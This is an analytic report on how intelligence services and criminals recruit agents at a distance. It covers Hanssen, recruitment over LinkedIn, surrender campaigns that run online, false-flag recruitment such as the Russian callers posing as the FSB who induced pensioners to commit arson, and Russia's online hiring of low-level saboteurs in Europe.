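### Hanssen: an agent Moscow never met

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence supervisor, shows how much an agent can do without meeting his handlers. He spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. According to Time's *The FBI Spy*, he never told the Russians his name and turned down their requests to meet. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* lists 27 letters from him, two telephone conversations, 22 packages he left at hidden sites and 33 that the Russians left for him. He supplied more than 6,000 pages of documents and received over $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

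The KGB could do without meeting Hanssen because his material showed he was genuine. He named three Soviet sources whom CIA officer Aldrich Ames also betrayed, so Moscow could check one spy against the other. Hanssen already knew how to hide and what was worth stealing, so he needed no training. He also knew how the FBI watched Soviet officers, so he had good reason to think that meeting one would be the most dangerous thing he could do. Distance may also have suited his personality. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) describes him as an awkward, uncommunicative loner.

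The arrangement left Moscow with very little control. When his handlers suggested more complicated drop sites farther away, Hanssen refused. When they told him they were keeping another $800,000 for him in a Moscow bank, he dismissed the account as the kind of fiction spymasters invent. He stopped spying in 1991 and did not successfully return until 1999. He tried once in between, approaching Russian military intelligence in 1993. By most published accounts, he walked up to one of its officers in a garage with a package of secrets, and the officer took him for a plant.

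For years, the FBI was convinced that this spy worked for the CIA, and it pursued an innocent CIA employee at length. In 2000, the Americans obtained material from inside Russian intelligence, including a recording of the man who called himself "Ramon". Hanssen's colleagues recognized his voice, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. Crime Library's *Robert Hanssen*, a popular account, adds that a former KGB official had sold the file and that the Russians had kept the plastic bags in which Hanssen delivered documents, with his fingerprints on them. The FBI moved Hanssen to a headquarters job where it could watch him, and arrested him on February 18, 2001, after he had gone to a drop site in a Virginia park. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

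Hiding his name kept anyone in Moscow from selling it, but did not protect him from someone who could sell the whole file. Tolkachev, who met his CIA handlers for years, was also betrayed from inside the agency, probably by Edward Lee Howard, an officer it had dismissed. A meeting does not appear to have first exposed either agent.

### First contact on LinkedIn

Professional networking sites have changed how recruiters make first contact more than how they reach an agreement. In February 2017 a supposed headhunter messaged Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was short of money, on LinkedIn and put him in touch with a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and April. He concluded that the man was an intelligence officer, took $25,000 and came home with a phone set up for secret messages. A jury convicted Mallory in 2018, and a judge sentenced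 him to 20 years.

In Mallory's case, the online part lasted weeks. He was spotted through the headhunter's message, and a consulting job gave him an ordinary reason to travel. His Chinese contact still brought him to China before asking for much, though the two men could have kept writing to each other. In China the officer could talk freely and hand over cash and equipment without worrying about the FBI.

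The recruitment of Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, began in person, though he is sometimes described as another LinkedIn recruit. After he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He later met Chinese intelligence officers repeatedly in China, and used LinkedIn when he began looking for Americans on their behalf. In 2018 he advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 résumés, about 90% of them from military and government personnel with security clearances.

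Yeo paid some of the people he found to write reports, the same small first request that case officers have long made over lunch. One was an Army officer at the Pentagon who confided in him about his tours in Afghanistan. Yeo, too, left the most dangerous request for a visit. In November 2019 he flew back to the United States intending to ask the officer for classified information, and the authorities arrested him on arrival. He pleaded guilty the next year.

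In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned members of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles. It said the supposed headhunters behind them were working for China's Ministry of State Security and trying to build long-term relationships. China denied this. MI5's director general had said in 2023 that suspected Chinese operatives had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That figure doesn't show how many people replied or agreed to anything, but it does show that a first approach now takes so few resources that a service can accept a very large number of failures.

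### The digital funnel

Some agencies now ask strangers to contact them. *From shadows to screens* (Schrijver and Wielders, 2026, Leiden University repository) compares two such campaigns. Ukraine's military intelligence service runs "I Want to Live", which invites Russian soldiers to surrender. The Dutch military police, the Marechaussee, spent three and a half weeks in 2024 looking for Eritrean witnesses against people smugglers. The study draws on an analysis of 192 of the Ukrainian campaign's posts, a discussion with five of its staff, and interviews with five people who had worked on the Dutch campaign.

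Both campaigns used what Schrijver and Wielders call a "digital funnel", named after the way marketers turn a large audience into a few customers. An advertisement or public post catches someone's attention. A website then explains what will happen if he gets in touch, often with a video of somebody who already has. He can ask a question anonymously before giving his name. Staff then check who he is and move him to a private channel. Schrijver and Wielders argue that this lets him send a first message without trusting any individual, and that a personal relationship becomes important only afterwards.

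The Ukrainian figures are rare evidence of how many people drop out. By October 2025 the campaign claimed more than a billion advertisement views, 50 million website visits and 52,000 applications. It had confirmed just over 400 surrenders through its own channels, fewer than one for every hundred applications. These are a wartime government's own numbers, and staff said the true number of surrenders was higher. Many applicants may have wanted to surrender but had no safe way to reach the Ukrainian lines.

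Recruiters and potential recruits both fear that the other is a plant. Russian intelligence created fake versions of the Ukrainian chatbot and website to catch would-be defectors, so a soldier who writes in cannot be certain who is reading. To address similar doubts, the Dutch issued a press release that let people check that the campaign was real.

Schrijver and Wielders say that the funnel does not replace the covert recruitment and handling of sources, which they think depends on sustained access, leverage and control. They assume this and did not test it. They interviewed none of the people the campaigns reached, and Wielders works for the Marechaussee. Still, a person can surrender or give a witness statement once and then stop, and neither campaign had to persuade someone to go back to his office and deceive his colleagues for years.

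### Which agents needed meetings

Espionage does not always require meetings. Hanssen managed without them because he had decided to spy before anyone approached him, could prove his access with documents and knew how to protect himself. Few agents have all three advantages. Tolkachev had the first two, and the CIA verified him almost entirely on paper. It might have kept running him without meetings, but a lost package would have put him in more danger than a walk with a case officer, and both sides thought they could do more in person.

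The case for meeting in person is strongest when the recruit is an insider who had no thought of spying until a recruiter suggested it. Published accounts of such people nearly always include meetings. Accounts from most of the Cold War are weak evidence that meetings are needed, because an officer then had few other ways to spend months getting to know somebody. The cases of Mallory and of Yeo's Army officer are better evidence, because the recruiters already had an online channel that worked and still chose to meet. Even this evidence comes from people who were caught, and a recruiter who kept everything online might not have been caught.

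People who do a single errand for pay are at the other end, and many never meet a handler at all.

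## False-flag recruitment: agents deceived about whom they serve

In false-flag recruitment, a recruiter persuades someone to work for one principal by claiming to represent another. The name comes from the naval trick of sailing under another country's flag to get close to an enemy. An agent can be deceived this way even if he meets his handler every month, and if they never meet, he has few ways to check whose orders he is following.

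"False flag" more often means an attack whose organizers want the public to blame somebody else. Everyone involved in such an attack may know who is behind it, whereas in false-flag recruitment the recruiter deceives the person doing the work. Both can happen at once. In August 2022 Yelena Belova, a 65-year-old Muscovite, set fire to a senior Russian military official's BMW and shouted "Glory to our beautiful Ukraine!" during her arrest. Anti-war channels on the messaging app Telegram were delighted. According to Meduza's *Arson by proxy*, callers had apparently persuaded her that burning the car would help Russian soldiers, and relatives said she supported the war.

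A recruiter lies about the principal mainly because the person would refuse to work for the real one. A West German who hated communism would not knowingly help East Germany, but she might help Denmark. The lie also protects the real principal, since a deceived agent can tell the police everything he knows and still name the wrong government. But it makes handling harder, because the recruiter can only ask for things the supposed principal would plausibly want, and any loyalty the agent feels is to that supposed principal.

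Recruiters have posed as another country's spy service, as allies in a cause, as ordinary employers and as the recruit's own authorities.

### Another country's service

During the Cold War, East Germany's foreign intelligence service sent men to West Germany to court secretaries in government offices. West German courts convicted several of the women, so the method is well documented. Some of the men also claimed to work for a Western country. Markus Wolf, who headed the East German service for more than 30 years, describes one such case in his memoirs. A man posing as a Danish officer courted Margarete, a devout Catholic who worked as an interpreter at NATO's military headquarters in France, and she agreed to pass him information. When she wanted to confess, the service had someone pose as a Danish priest.

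Denmark belonged to NATO, so Margarete could tell herself that she was only informing an ally. But she was also in love with the man, so it's hard to know how much the Danish story mattered. Most of the details come from a retired spymaster who had good reason to make his service look clever.

The evidence for a much-cited Israeli case is weaker. In January 2012 the historian Mark Perry reported in *Israeli Spies Claim To Be American* that officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni militant group that had killed Iranian officials and civilians. The Israelis supposedly carried American passports and dollars, and met Jundallah officials in London and elsewhere. Perry relied on two serving American intelligence officers, who described secret memos to him, and four retired ones, who confirmed that the operation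 had existed. He named none of them and did not publish the memos.

A senior Israeli official called the report "absolute nonsense". The Forward's *Israel Denies CIA Impersonation Report* says that Israel usually doesn't comment on such stories, but officials feared that silence would revive an old quarrel with American intelligence over Jonathan Pollard, an American who had spied for Israel. That fear would have given them a reason to deny the report whether or not it was true. Chris Toensing, then editor of Middle East Report, wrote for its publisher, MERIP, that Perry had very good contacts. He added that many people at the Pentagon and the CIA disliked their Israeli counterparts, and that Washington was anxious to distance itself from the recent killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist. Six sources make the story plausible, but they may have shared a motive for telling it.

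If Perry was right, the Americans bore much of the risk. A captured Jundallah member would have told Iran, believing it, that the CIA had recruited him. One of Perry's sources said the White House worried about this kind of danger to Americans.

Counterintelligence officers also use false flags to test people they suspect. In September 2009 an undercover FBI employee telephoned Stewart Nozette, an American space scientist who had held top secret clearances, and claimed to work for the Mossad. Nozette met him the same day and agreed to provide information for money. He later left classified material about American satellites in a post office box. Prosecutors did not accuse Israel of wrongdoing. Nozette pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011, and a judge sentenced him to 13 years in prison.

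The FBI recorded the meetings, so there is little doubt about what Nozette thought he was doing. He had been a paid consultant to an Israeli state-owned aerospace company for about a decade, and he told the undercover man he had assumed he was already working for Israeli intelligence. The FBI had chosen a lie he already half believed, so his case is poor evidence of how a scientist without those ties would have responded.

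### A cause or a paying job

A recruiter can pretend to share a group's beliefs. *More of the Same* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, describes one such effort. After the 2024 riots in Britain, the operators of a new network of Russian-backed Telegram channels posed as right-wing extremists. They encouraged people in Britain to attack mosques and Muslims, and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque. ICCT links the network to Islamophobic graffiti on several Islamic sites in London in January 2025, but does not give its evidence for the link or say whether anyone was paid.

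A British nationalist might well refuse to work for Moscow, but he would have much less reason to refuse people he took for fellow nationalists. If he already wants to attack a mosque, being asked to attack one will not make him suspicious either. In another case that ICCT describes, a hired arsonist failed to burn down a house, and his Russian handlers then offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of color lived in the house.

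Other recruiters say they are hiring for a job. *Teenage saboteurs* (2026), by the independent Russian outlet Mediazona, examines cases in which anonymous clients pay teenagers to burn railway equipment. It reports that the clients often say the owner and the insurance company have agreed to split a payout, which explains why someone would pay for a fire and want it kept quiet. A boy who believes this knows he is committing a crime but thinks it is a minor one. The clients don't mention that Russian law may treat it as sabotage or terrorism. Pavel Khazov was 15 when he and a friend burned a locomotive cab in August 2024 after seeing an advertisement on Telegram. A court sentenced him to nine years.

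The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, has made similar offers itself. In March 2026 its branch in the Sverdlovsk region described a "social experiment" to find people who would commit sabotage for money. It said it had found ten candidates in three hours and handed them over to law enforcement, but did not say how many people it had approached.

Some employers tell their recruits a story that involves no crime. In October 2022 a truck carrying industrial plastic film exploded on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea, killing the driver and four people in a nearby car. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had hidden explosives in the film and sent it through ordinary freight companies in several countries. In November 2025 a Russian military court gave life sentences to eight people who had handled the shipment or provided related services. *Political Repression and Political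 Prisoners in Russia in 2025* (2026), published by the Russian human rights project Political Prisoners Memorial, argues that none of them knew about the explosives. One defendant, Oleg Antipov, had gone to the FSB himself and told it everything he knew.

The SBU told the media that it had used these people "without their knowledge". It might have said that to protect real helpers, but the prosecution also produced no evidence that the defendants had known about the explosives. In June 2025 the SBU similarly used long-distance drivers to transport prefabricated houses with drones hidden inside to places close to Russian airfields. It did not have to persuade the drivers to do anything beyond their normal work. Workers who take jobs online may likewise be unable to tell whether a person or an AI system hired them.

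### Callers who claimed to be the FSB

In the best-documented false-flag campaign of recent years, recruits were led to believe they were serving their own government. Since 2022, callers posing as Russian bank staff or security officers have persuaded people in Russia to set fire to military recruitment offices, banks and police cars.

Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025) counts six such attacks in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Anti-war arson attacks fell from 71 to 21 to one over the same three years. The largest wave came in December 2024. Mediazona counted 34 attacks from December 13 to 22, according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions*, and later counted 65 up to December 27. Mediazona's running total had reached 309 by March 10, 2026, according to Political Prisoners Memorial.

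Eleven of the first 16 known attackers were over 55, and one of the others had a mild mental disability, but the December suspects were more varied. On December 20, police in and around St. Petersburg reported cases against people aged 17, 18 and 20, and the next day they arrested two elderly women for setting fire to a police vehicle. In Yekaterinburg, 21-year-old Dmitry Baranov had reportedly sent the callers 3 million rubles, almost $30,000, before he threw petrol bombs at a recruitment office.

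None of the convicted attackers whose cases Mediazona examined had a clear anti-war stance. Their character references often described them as patriots who supported the president. Such people would presumably have hung up on anyone who asked them to burn a recruitment office on Ukraine's behalf.

Mediazona read 45 published verdicts, 24 of which recounted the defendant's testimony in detail. A caller would claim to be from a bank, the police or the FSB and send forged identity cards or official letters. He would say that criminals were about to steal the victim's savings or borrow money in her name, and that she could prevent this by moving her savings to a "safe account" and taking out the loans herself first. The callers kept the money, and for most victims the scheme ended there.

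Others received a second proposal. The callers said the criminals were inside a particular building and that a fire or other disturbance would help the authorities catch them. They told Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old in St. Petersburg, that taking part was her duty as a citizen. They promised her a state reward of 50,000 rubles and threatened her with a debt of a million rubles if she refused. In August 2023 she went to a recruitment office, dropped her bottle of flammable liquid at the door and lit the spill, then went home expecting thanks.

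The callers would tell a victim that her money had gone to the Ukrainian army, which could mean a treason charge, and then offer her a way to clear her name by helping the FSB. If she feared the FSB, she had a strong reason to obey its supposed officer. Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, Russian journalists who cover the security services, argue in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that this works because Russians have learned over decades not to question those services. That may explain part of it, but they don't compare Russians with people elsewhere. Fraudsters in other countries also pose as officials, and perhaps they ask only for money because that is all they want.

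The callers also kept their victims away from anyone who might object, telling them not to discuss the matter and having some sign a supposed agreement to protect state secrets. One 82-year-old in Perm spoke to the callers 155 times in nine days, far more often than Tolkachev met his CIA case officers in five years. Shortly before an attack, the callers stayed in constant contact and often had the victim point a phone camera at the scene so they could watch.

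Defendants have good reason to exaggerate how thoroughly they were deceived. But in 26 of the 45 verdicts, judges accepted that the defendants had been deceived and convicted them anyway. The FSB has even published messages in which a caller tried to frighten someone the FSB was prosecuting.

Almost all of the first 16 arson attempts failed, and most caused no damage. Some people attacked guarded buildings in front of cameras and didn't try to leave. The December 2024 wave caused more disruption. An explosion damaged cash machines and broke windows at a bank in St. Petersburg, and fireworks forced people to evacuate shopping centers and a post office in the Moscow area. The organizers didn't need competent arsonists if they mainly wanted to frighten people and keep the police busy.

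Nobody knows how many people refused. Petr Vetchinkin, an 18-year-old student in Moscow, died by suicide shortly before New Year's Day 2025. His mother said he had been in constant contact with unknown callers that day and had refused to carry out an attack.

### The sentences

Mediazona knew of 56 verdicts in January 2025, including 30 suspended sentences and 13 prison terms. The sentence depended largely on the charge. All five people convicted of terrorism went to prison, including Ekaterina Babaeva, who received 13 years after her 17-year-old son threw a petrol bomb at a recruitment office while she filmed it for the callers. As of January 2025, prosecutors had brought terrorism charges in 28 of the 132 cases with known charges (21%). For the December 2024 wave, Political Prisoners Memorial reports 16 out of 33 (48%).

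Some recent sentences have been longer still. Ivan Zelinsky, a pensioner who burned a police car in central Moscow during that wave, received 16 years, according to News.ru's *Суд огласил приговор пенсионеру, спалившему авто полиции на Арбате*. Aleksei Belozersky threw three petrol bombs at a recruitment office in 2023, then went to the police and explained what had happened. He received 14 years in September 2025. The New Times' *50-year-old Yekaterinburg resident sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2025) puts the damage at 2,700 rubles. Yet 69-year-old Irina Mineeva, who set fire to a railway relay cabinet on a stranger's instructions, paid a 90,000-ruble fine. Russian investigators say even coercion does not remove criminal liability.

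### Who organized the calls

Russian officials blame Ukraine. The FSB says most of the callers work from there, and the Prosecutor General's Office says groups connected with the Ukrainian government finance them. The Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the campaign.

There is good evidence that call centers in Ukraine were defrauding people for profit before the full-scale invasion in 2022. Researchers at the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime found that some of these businesses later appealed to patriotism in job advertisements. The researchers also said the owners moved the stolen money offshore, while a senior manager at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, claimed about 40% of it went to the Ukrainian armed forces.

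Accounts differ on who decided that the victims should commit arson. A fraudster told the Russian outlet Verstka that his office had a supervisor linked to the SBU. According to Political Prisoners Memorial's summary, he first said that managers and staff had come up with the attacks to amuse themselves, then admitted that they also assigned attacks at the request of people above them. An anonymous source in the Ukrainian president's office told Verstka that the attacks were the direct work of the SBU.

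Neither source gave a name, and the fraudster's account is inconsistent. The timing of the attacks is more persuasive. Mediazona argues that the fraudsters' own initiative cannot explain the waves in July and August 2023, during the March 2024 presidential election and in December 2024. During the election, callers who had been sending people to attack recruitment offices suddenly had at least 47 people attack polling stations. This suggests that someone coordinated at least the large waves, but not that the SBU ordered every attack. Bored or vindictive fraudsters could easily have arranged some themselves, and one caller laughed while a woman set off fireworks in a bank.

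Recruiters now also use deceived people for more than setting small fires. In December 2025, police in the southern Russian town of Volgodonsk stopped a 16-year-old girl with a large rucksack near the city hall. Callers posing as FSB officers had told her that it contained money and that delivering it would help them catch a corrupt official. It contained a bomb large enough to destroy part of the building. According to Soldatov and Borogan, she did not know what she was carrying. The callers had lied about both the task and who they were, and she would almost certainly have refused if she had known the truth about either.

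### Where the deception breaks

A false flag is most at risk when the recruit asks for proof he can check independently. Few of the people in the Russian verdicts did so. When Eduard Ovcharenko, a sailor from Nakhodka, had doubts about burning a recruitment office, the callers convinced him with a photograph of an order supposedly assigning him a task of state importance. Another caller invited a woman to look up his name and number online. In both cases, the recruiter chose the proof. Ovcharenko could have learned more by going to an FSB office, but the callers had forbidden many of their victims to speak to anyone.

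A false-flag story is also harder to believe when the task doesn't suit the supposed principal. Denmark might well want NATO documents, and a dishonest property owner might want a fire, but it is much harder to explain why the FSB would need a pensioner to burn a Russian army office. The callers said that the fire would give a signal, block a door or cause panic among the criminals inside. Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, found the story unconvincing and refused. The supposed officer then resorted to coercion, threatening his family, and Vaitzel later faced trial for arson.

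Friends and relatives often saw the fraud at once. Elena Degtereva, a cleaner in Komsomolsk-on-Amur, made petrol bombs in front of her son, who told her that the callers were fraudsters and stood in her way, but she pushed him aside. Zhanna Romanovskaya, a clerk in Vladimir, told her boss that she was working with the FSB and could not discuss it. He told her that someone was deceiving her, but she didn't believe him. Court records understate how often such warnings work, because they leave out anyone who listened and stayed at home.

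Some recruits discover the deception during the job. Mikhail Riumin, one of the truck drivers in the June 2025 drone attack, phoned his wife to say that drones were coming out of his truck, and she told him to call the police. Others keep believing the story even after the police arrive. A 67-year-old woman in Nizhny Tagil got another call during her arrest, and the caller told her that the officers were fake. An arrest is the one time a deceived recruit faces real officials, so the callers tried to discredit them.

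Kurbanova learned the truth at two in the morning, when plainclothes officers knocked on her door. She described in detail how the callers had deceived her, but the court sentenced her to ten years. Victims of the telephone campaign could usually offer only voices, false names and account details, whereas a captured agent who has met his handler may be able to describe him. In 27 of the 45 verdicts Mediazona read, the authorities had opened separate proceedings against unidentified people.

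## Online recruitment of low-level agents for sabotage and espionage

The pensioners who set fires for callers posing as the FSB thought they were helping the police. Most people Russia hires online to commit sabotage elsewhere in Europe know they are breaking the law. They do it for money, often without knowing who is paying.

### Why Russia began hiring strangers

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Officials told the Financial Times that the expulsions forced the FSB and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to change their methods, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The two services turned to criminals, migrants and unemployed people who would do minor jobs for little money. Former recruiters for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, who had signed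 up fighters in poor Russian regions, helped look for Europeans who were short of money. An investigation by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, gives the same explanation for the change, based on court records and security sources.

The expulsions may be only part of the reason. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), a study by the American research organization CNA, describes a wider Russian preference for quantity over precision, similar to the army's willingness to accept huge losses in its assaults. CNA thinks the first signs may go back to 2014. If Russia hires strangers only because it lacks officers abroad, it should do so less once it has rebuilt its networks, but it will carry on if it likes the low price. According to an opinion article in UnHerd (2026), Western intelligence reported a new wave of attacks on Europe's arms industry in August 2026,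 outsourced to local gang members. Either explanation could account for these attacks.

### From an advertisement to a paid task

In July 2024, journalists posing as Valeri Ivanov, a fictional 26-year-old Estonian land surveyor, wrote to a Telegram account called "Privet Bot" ("privet" is Russian for "hi") and asked whether they could earn some money. They describe the conversation in *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), published by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative reporters.

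The Privet Bot account found people through advertisements, at least eight of which appeared over about a year on Grey Zone, a Wagner-linked Telegram channel with around 550,000 subscribers. Others ran on Facebook and the gaming platform Steam. One advertisement showed industrial fires in Romania supposedly started by Russian sympathizers, with a message that there were more people like them. The footage came from unrelated accidents.

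Ivanov first chose a language and a country from automated menus. He then seemed to be dealing with a person, who asked for proof of identity and wanted to know about his military training and whether he had ever killed anyone. The recruiter was sorry to hear that Ivanov was alone, because a group could do more. He offered $10,000 for burning a tank or an armored vehicle, and the same for a murder, but first he wanted Ivanov to practice with a petrol bomb and send a video. He would pay in cryptocurrency once a mission was complete. When Ivanov asked for the address of a target, the recruiter told him to find one himself.

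The reporters showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies, and four of them said it closely resembled cases they had dealt with. Some experts at a Warsaw workshop in November 2025 had also posed as recruits. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by the London defense research institute RUSI, reports that recruiters asked these experts only for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked nothing, and gave them a list of tasks to choose from.

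These recruiters try to learn in one conversation and one practice task what a case officer would spend months learning. They can be careless because a false volunteer would do them far less harm than one sent by the KGB could do to the CIA. After the journalists asked Telegram for comment, the company blocked Grey Zone and several smaller channels for app users with EU phone numbers, but nobody learned who had been writing to Ivanov.

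Recruiters also approach people directly. Euronews (2025) reports that they watch pro-Russian channels for users who regularly like and comment on posts. ICCT, which keeps one of the two main public datasets on these cases, says that some recruiters present tasks to teenagers as a game, with information to collect or items to deliver. It also finds that friends played a crucial part in recruiting young people. Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas often received online offers from people they had reason to trust, acquaintances from before the war who now worked for the GRU.

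Recruits usually start with a simple task for very little money, and film it to prove they did it. The tasks and payments then grow, and in some cases the tasks end in arson or a bombing. Case officers use the same logic when they start by asking for something as minor as a telephone directory.

### How many people act alone, and how many only once

ICCT compiles its dataset with GLOBSEC, a research institute in Bratislava. By February 2026, they had attributed 151 incidents in Europe since February 2022 to Russia and identified 172 people involved. Poland had the most incidents (31), followed by France (20). About 95% of the people were ordinary citizens with no formal ties to Russian intelligence. Money was by far the most important motive. Forty-four people had criminal records, 11 were under 18, and about half had traveled to the target country for the operation and left straight afterwards.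 Most of these travelers received only a few hundred euros.

About 90% of the 172 people acted with at least one other person, which does not fit the popular idea of a lone saboteur whom Russia hires once. Bart Schuurman, a researcher at Leiden University, studied 145 low-level agents in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (2026), combining statistics on their backgrounds and roles with a network analysis of their connections. Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were overrepresented. More than a third had taken part in several operations, which also challenges the idea that Russia hires such agents only once, and more than a quarter had been active in several countries.

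The networks were hierarchical, with intelligence officers working through handlers and intermediaries. This structure should have let Moscow deny involvement, but the officers did not always keep to it, and some left direct links between themselves and the people doing the work. *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), an earlier version of the published article *Russia's low-level agents*, covered 127 people and used the common term "disposable agents".

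The intelligence scholar Kevin Riehle, writing in The Moscow Times, also objects to the word "disposable". He argues that Russian services, like their Soviet predecessors, hope their low-level agents will progress to more important work, and that Western authorities who dismiss these agents may overlook the ones who do. However, reuse alone doesn't prove that the services value these people, since a recruiter may use someone several times and still be willing to let the police arrest him. According to RUSI's workshop participants, recruiters often fail to pay their agents and do nothing to protect them.

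Both datasets cover only people whom the authorities identified and connected to Russia. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and investigators rarely find out who was responsible. Police who arrest one member of a group can find the others through his phone, while someone who burns a truck alone leaves fewer leads, so the true share who act in groups is probably below 90%. The effect on Schuurman's figures is harder to guess. People who carry out several operations have more chances to get caught, which would make reuse look more common than it is. But an arrest also prevents later operations, and a man convicted of one fire may have set others, which would make reuse look less common than it is.

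The two sets of researchers also rely on the same small pool of known cases, so their datasets probably overlap heavily and do not independently confirm each other. The datasets do show that group work and repeat work are common among the people who have been identified.

The number of incidents depends on what researchers include. RUSI cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, which counted 34 cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2024, up from 12 in 2023 and two in 2022. ICCT's larger total includes incidents involving stickers and paint. ICCT also keeps adding earlier incidents as they come to light. Of the 41 in its latest update, 29 happened before the previous report, so the figures for the most recent months are almost certainly too low.

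ICCT and GLOBSEC found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in only 26 of the 172 people. They call this group "believers" and give as an example the men who burned a London warehouse for Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old. This account of the men's motives conflicts with the court records.

### The warehouse in Leyton

Earl lived with his parents in Leicestershire, worked for his father and sold cocaine. In June 2023 he joined a small Wagner channel on Telegram and was soon talking to two accounts, "Lucky Strike" and the same "Privet Bot" that later wrote to Ivanov. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb describes what followed in her sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025).

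On March 16, 2024, Privet Bot asked Earl whether he could get into bank accounts holding money meant for Ukraine, and asked him to find other people who shared their views. The first job Earl managed to arrange was a fire at an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, where two companies shipped goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment.

On March 20, Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact who worked at Gatwick Airport and wanted money for ketamine. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a college friend who was off work with an injured leg, and offered him £20,000. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, who was 19 and effectively homeless. Asmena found a driver through his mother.

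They bought petrol on the way and reached the estate shortly before midnight. Rose set the fire while Mensah sent live video to Earl. A truck driver in his cab next to the warehouse tried to put out the fire, and people living in nearby apartments had to leave. Nobody was hurt. Sixty firefighters dealt with the fire, which caused about £1.3 million in total damage.

Mensah reported to Earl within 20 minutes and soon began asking for his money. Earl's principals complained that the job had been clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told Reeves that the job had not been up to Wagner's standards and that he would get nothing.

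They still gave Earl work. The day after the fire, he told a contact about a job burning a warehouse in the Czech Republic for 35,000. He then had someone film a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair owned by Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman who had criticized President Putin, and discussed kidnapping Chichvarkin. Privet Bot now insisted on approving the next fire and knowing its time and place in advance. Reeves, who by then knew he was dealing with Wagner, offered Mensah £20,000 to £30,000 to find someone for an explosion. Earl also approached Ashton Evans, a 19-year-old in Wales who had been buying cocaine from him, and they agreed on £25,000.

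Local police first treated the Leyton fire as an ordinary case. Counter-terrorism detectives took over after a warehouse belonging to the same company burned in Madrid, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. They arrested Earl in a store parking lot on April 10, three weeks after the fire and before anyone had attacked the Mayfair businesses. His phone still held his messages with the Wagner accounts. The arsonists were careless too. The Crown Prosecution Service says cameras filmed them, their car was registered to the driver, and Rose dropped a knife with his DNA on it.

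In October 2025 the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in custody, Reeves to 12, Mensah to nine, Rose to eight years and ten months, and Asmena to seven years. Evans received nine years for drug dealing and for failing to tell the police what he knew. The jury acquitted the driver. Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023.

Earl's lawyers presented him as a lonely young man whom Wagner had groomed, but the judge did not accept this. Earl had expressed some support for Russia's war, but she thought this might have been role play and concluded that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". She also accepted that neither Reeves nor the three arsonists had known the purpose of the fire until afterwards. Men who did not know they were working for Russia are unlikely to have acted out of loyalty to it. ICCT's count of 26 believers may be too high if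 it classified other groups by their leader's online posts.

The Russians had to win over only one person in this group, Earl, and he approached them. The others joined because someone they knew asked them. Reeves and Mensah had been to college together, and the driver was a family acquaintance. A recruiter who asks for a group therefore benefits from personal trust that he did not build. Once the Russians had recruited Earl, he and his contacts put together an arson team, apparently in a single day.

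### Teenagers carrying bombs

Many of the minors in ICCT's dataset were Ukrainian refugees who had come to other European countries without their parents and had no steady income. Recruiters lied to them about the work, and they often did not know who had really hired them. Inside Ukraine, some teenagers have done far more dangerous jobs. In March 2025, an explosion near the railway station in the western city of Ivano-Frankivsk killed a 17-year-old and badly injured a 15-year-old. Ukraine's SBU said that Russian handlers had recruited the boys online by promising them money, then detonated the bomb remotely while they were carrying it.

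In that account, the handlers got their explosion, did not have to pay, and had one fewer witness. But the SBU is a party to the war and has good reason to warn teenagers that answering such an offer could kill them. Homemade bombs also sometimes go off by accident, and outsiders can't easily tell an accident from a deliberate detonation, although Ukrainian officials have reported several cases like this one. The girl with the rucksack in Volgodonsk suggests that Russia is not alone in giving bombs to children.

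### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran has had no embassy in Israel since its 1979 revolution, so it has no diplomats there to recruit people in person. It also looks for recruits online. According to *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026), the Israeli authorities have arrested dozens of people since the first major case became public in September 2024. The accusations range from photographing officials and military sites to planning attacks.

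The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, published its annual report in February 2026. According to a summary by the Egyptian outlet Elbalad, prosecutors charged 25 Israelis and foreign residents with spying for Iran in 2025, and the Shin Bet foiled 120 separate Iranian espionage operations. Recruitment attempts rose by 400% from 2024. The Shin Bet can count only the attempts it hears about, so some of the increase may reflect more reporting.

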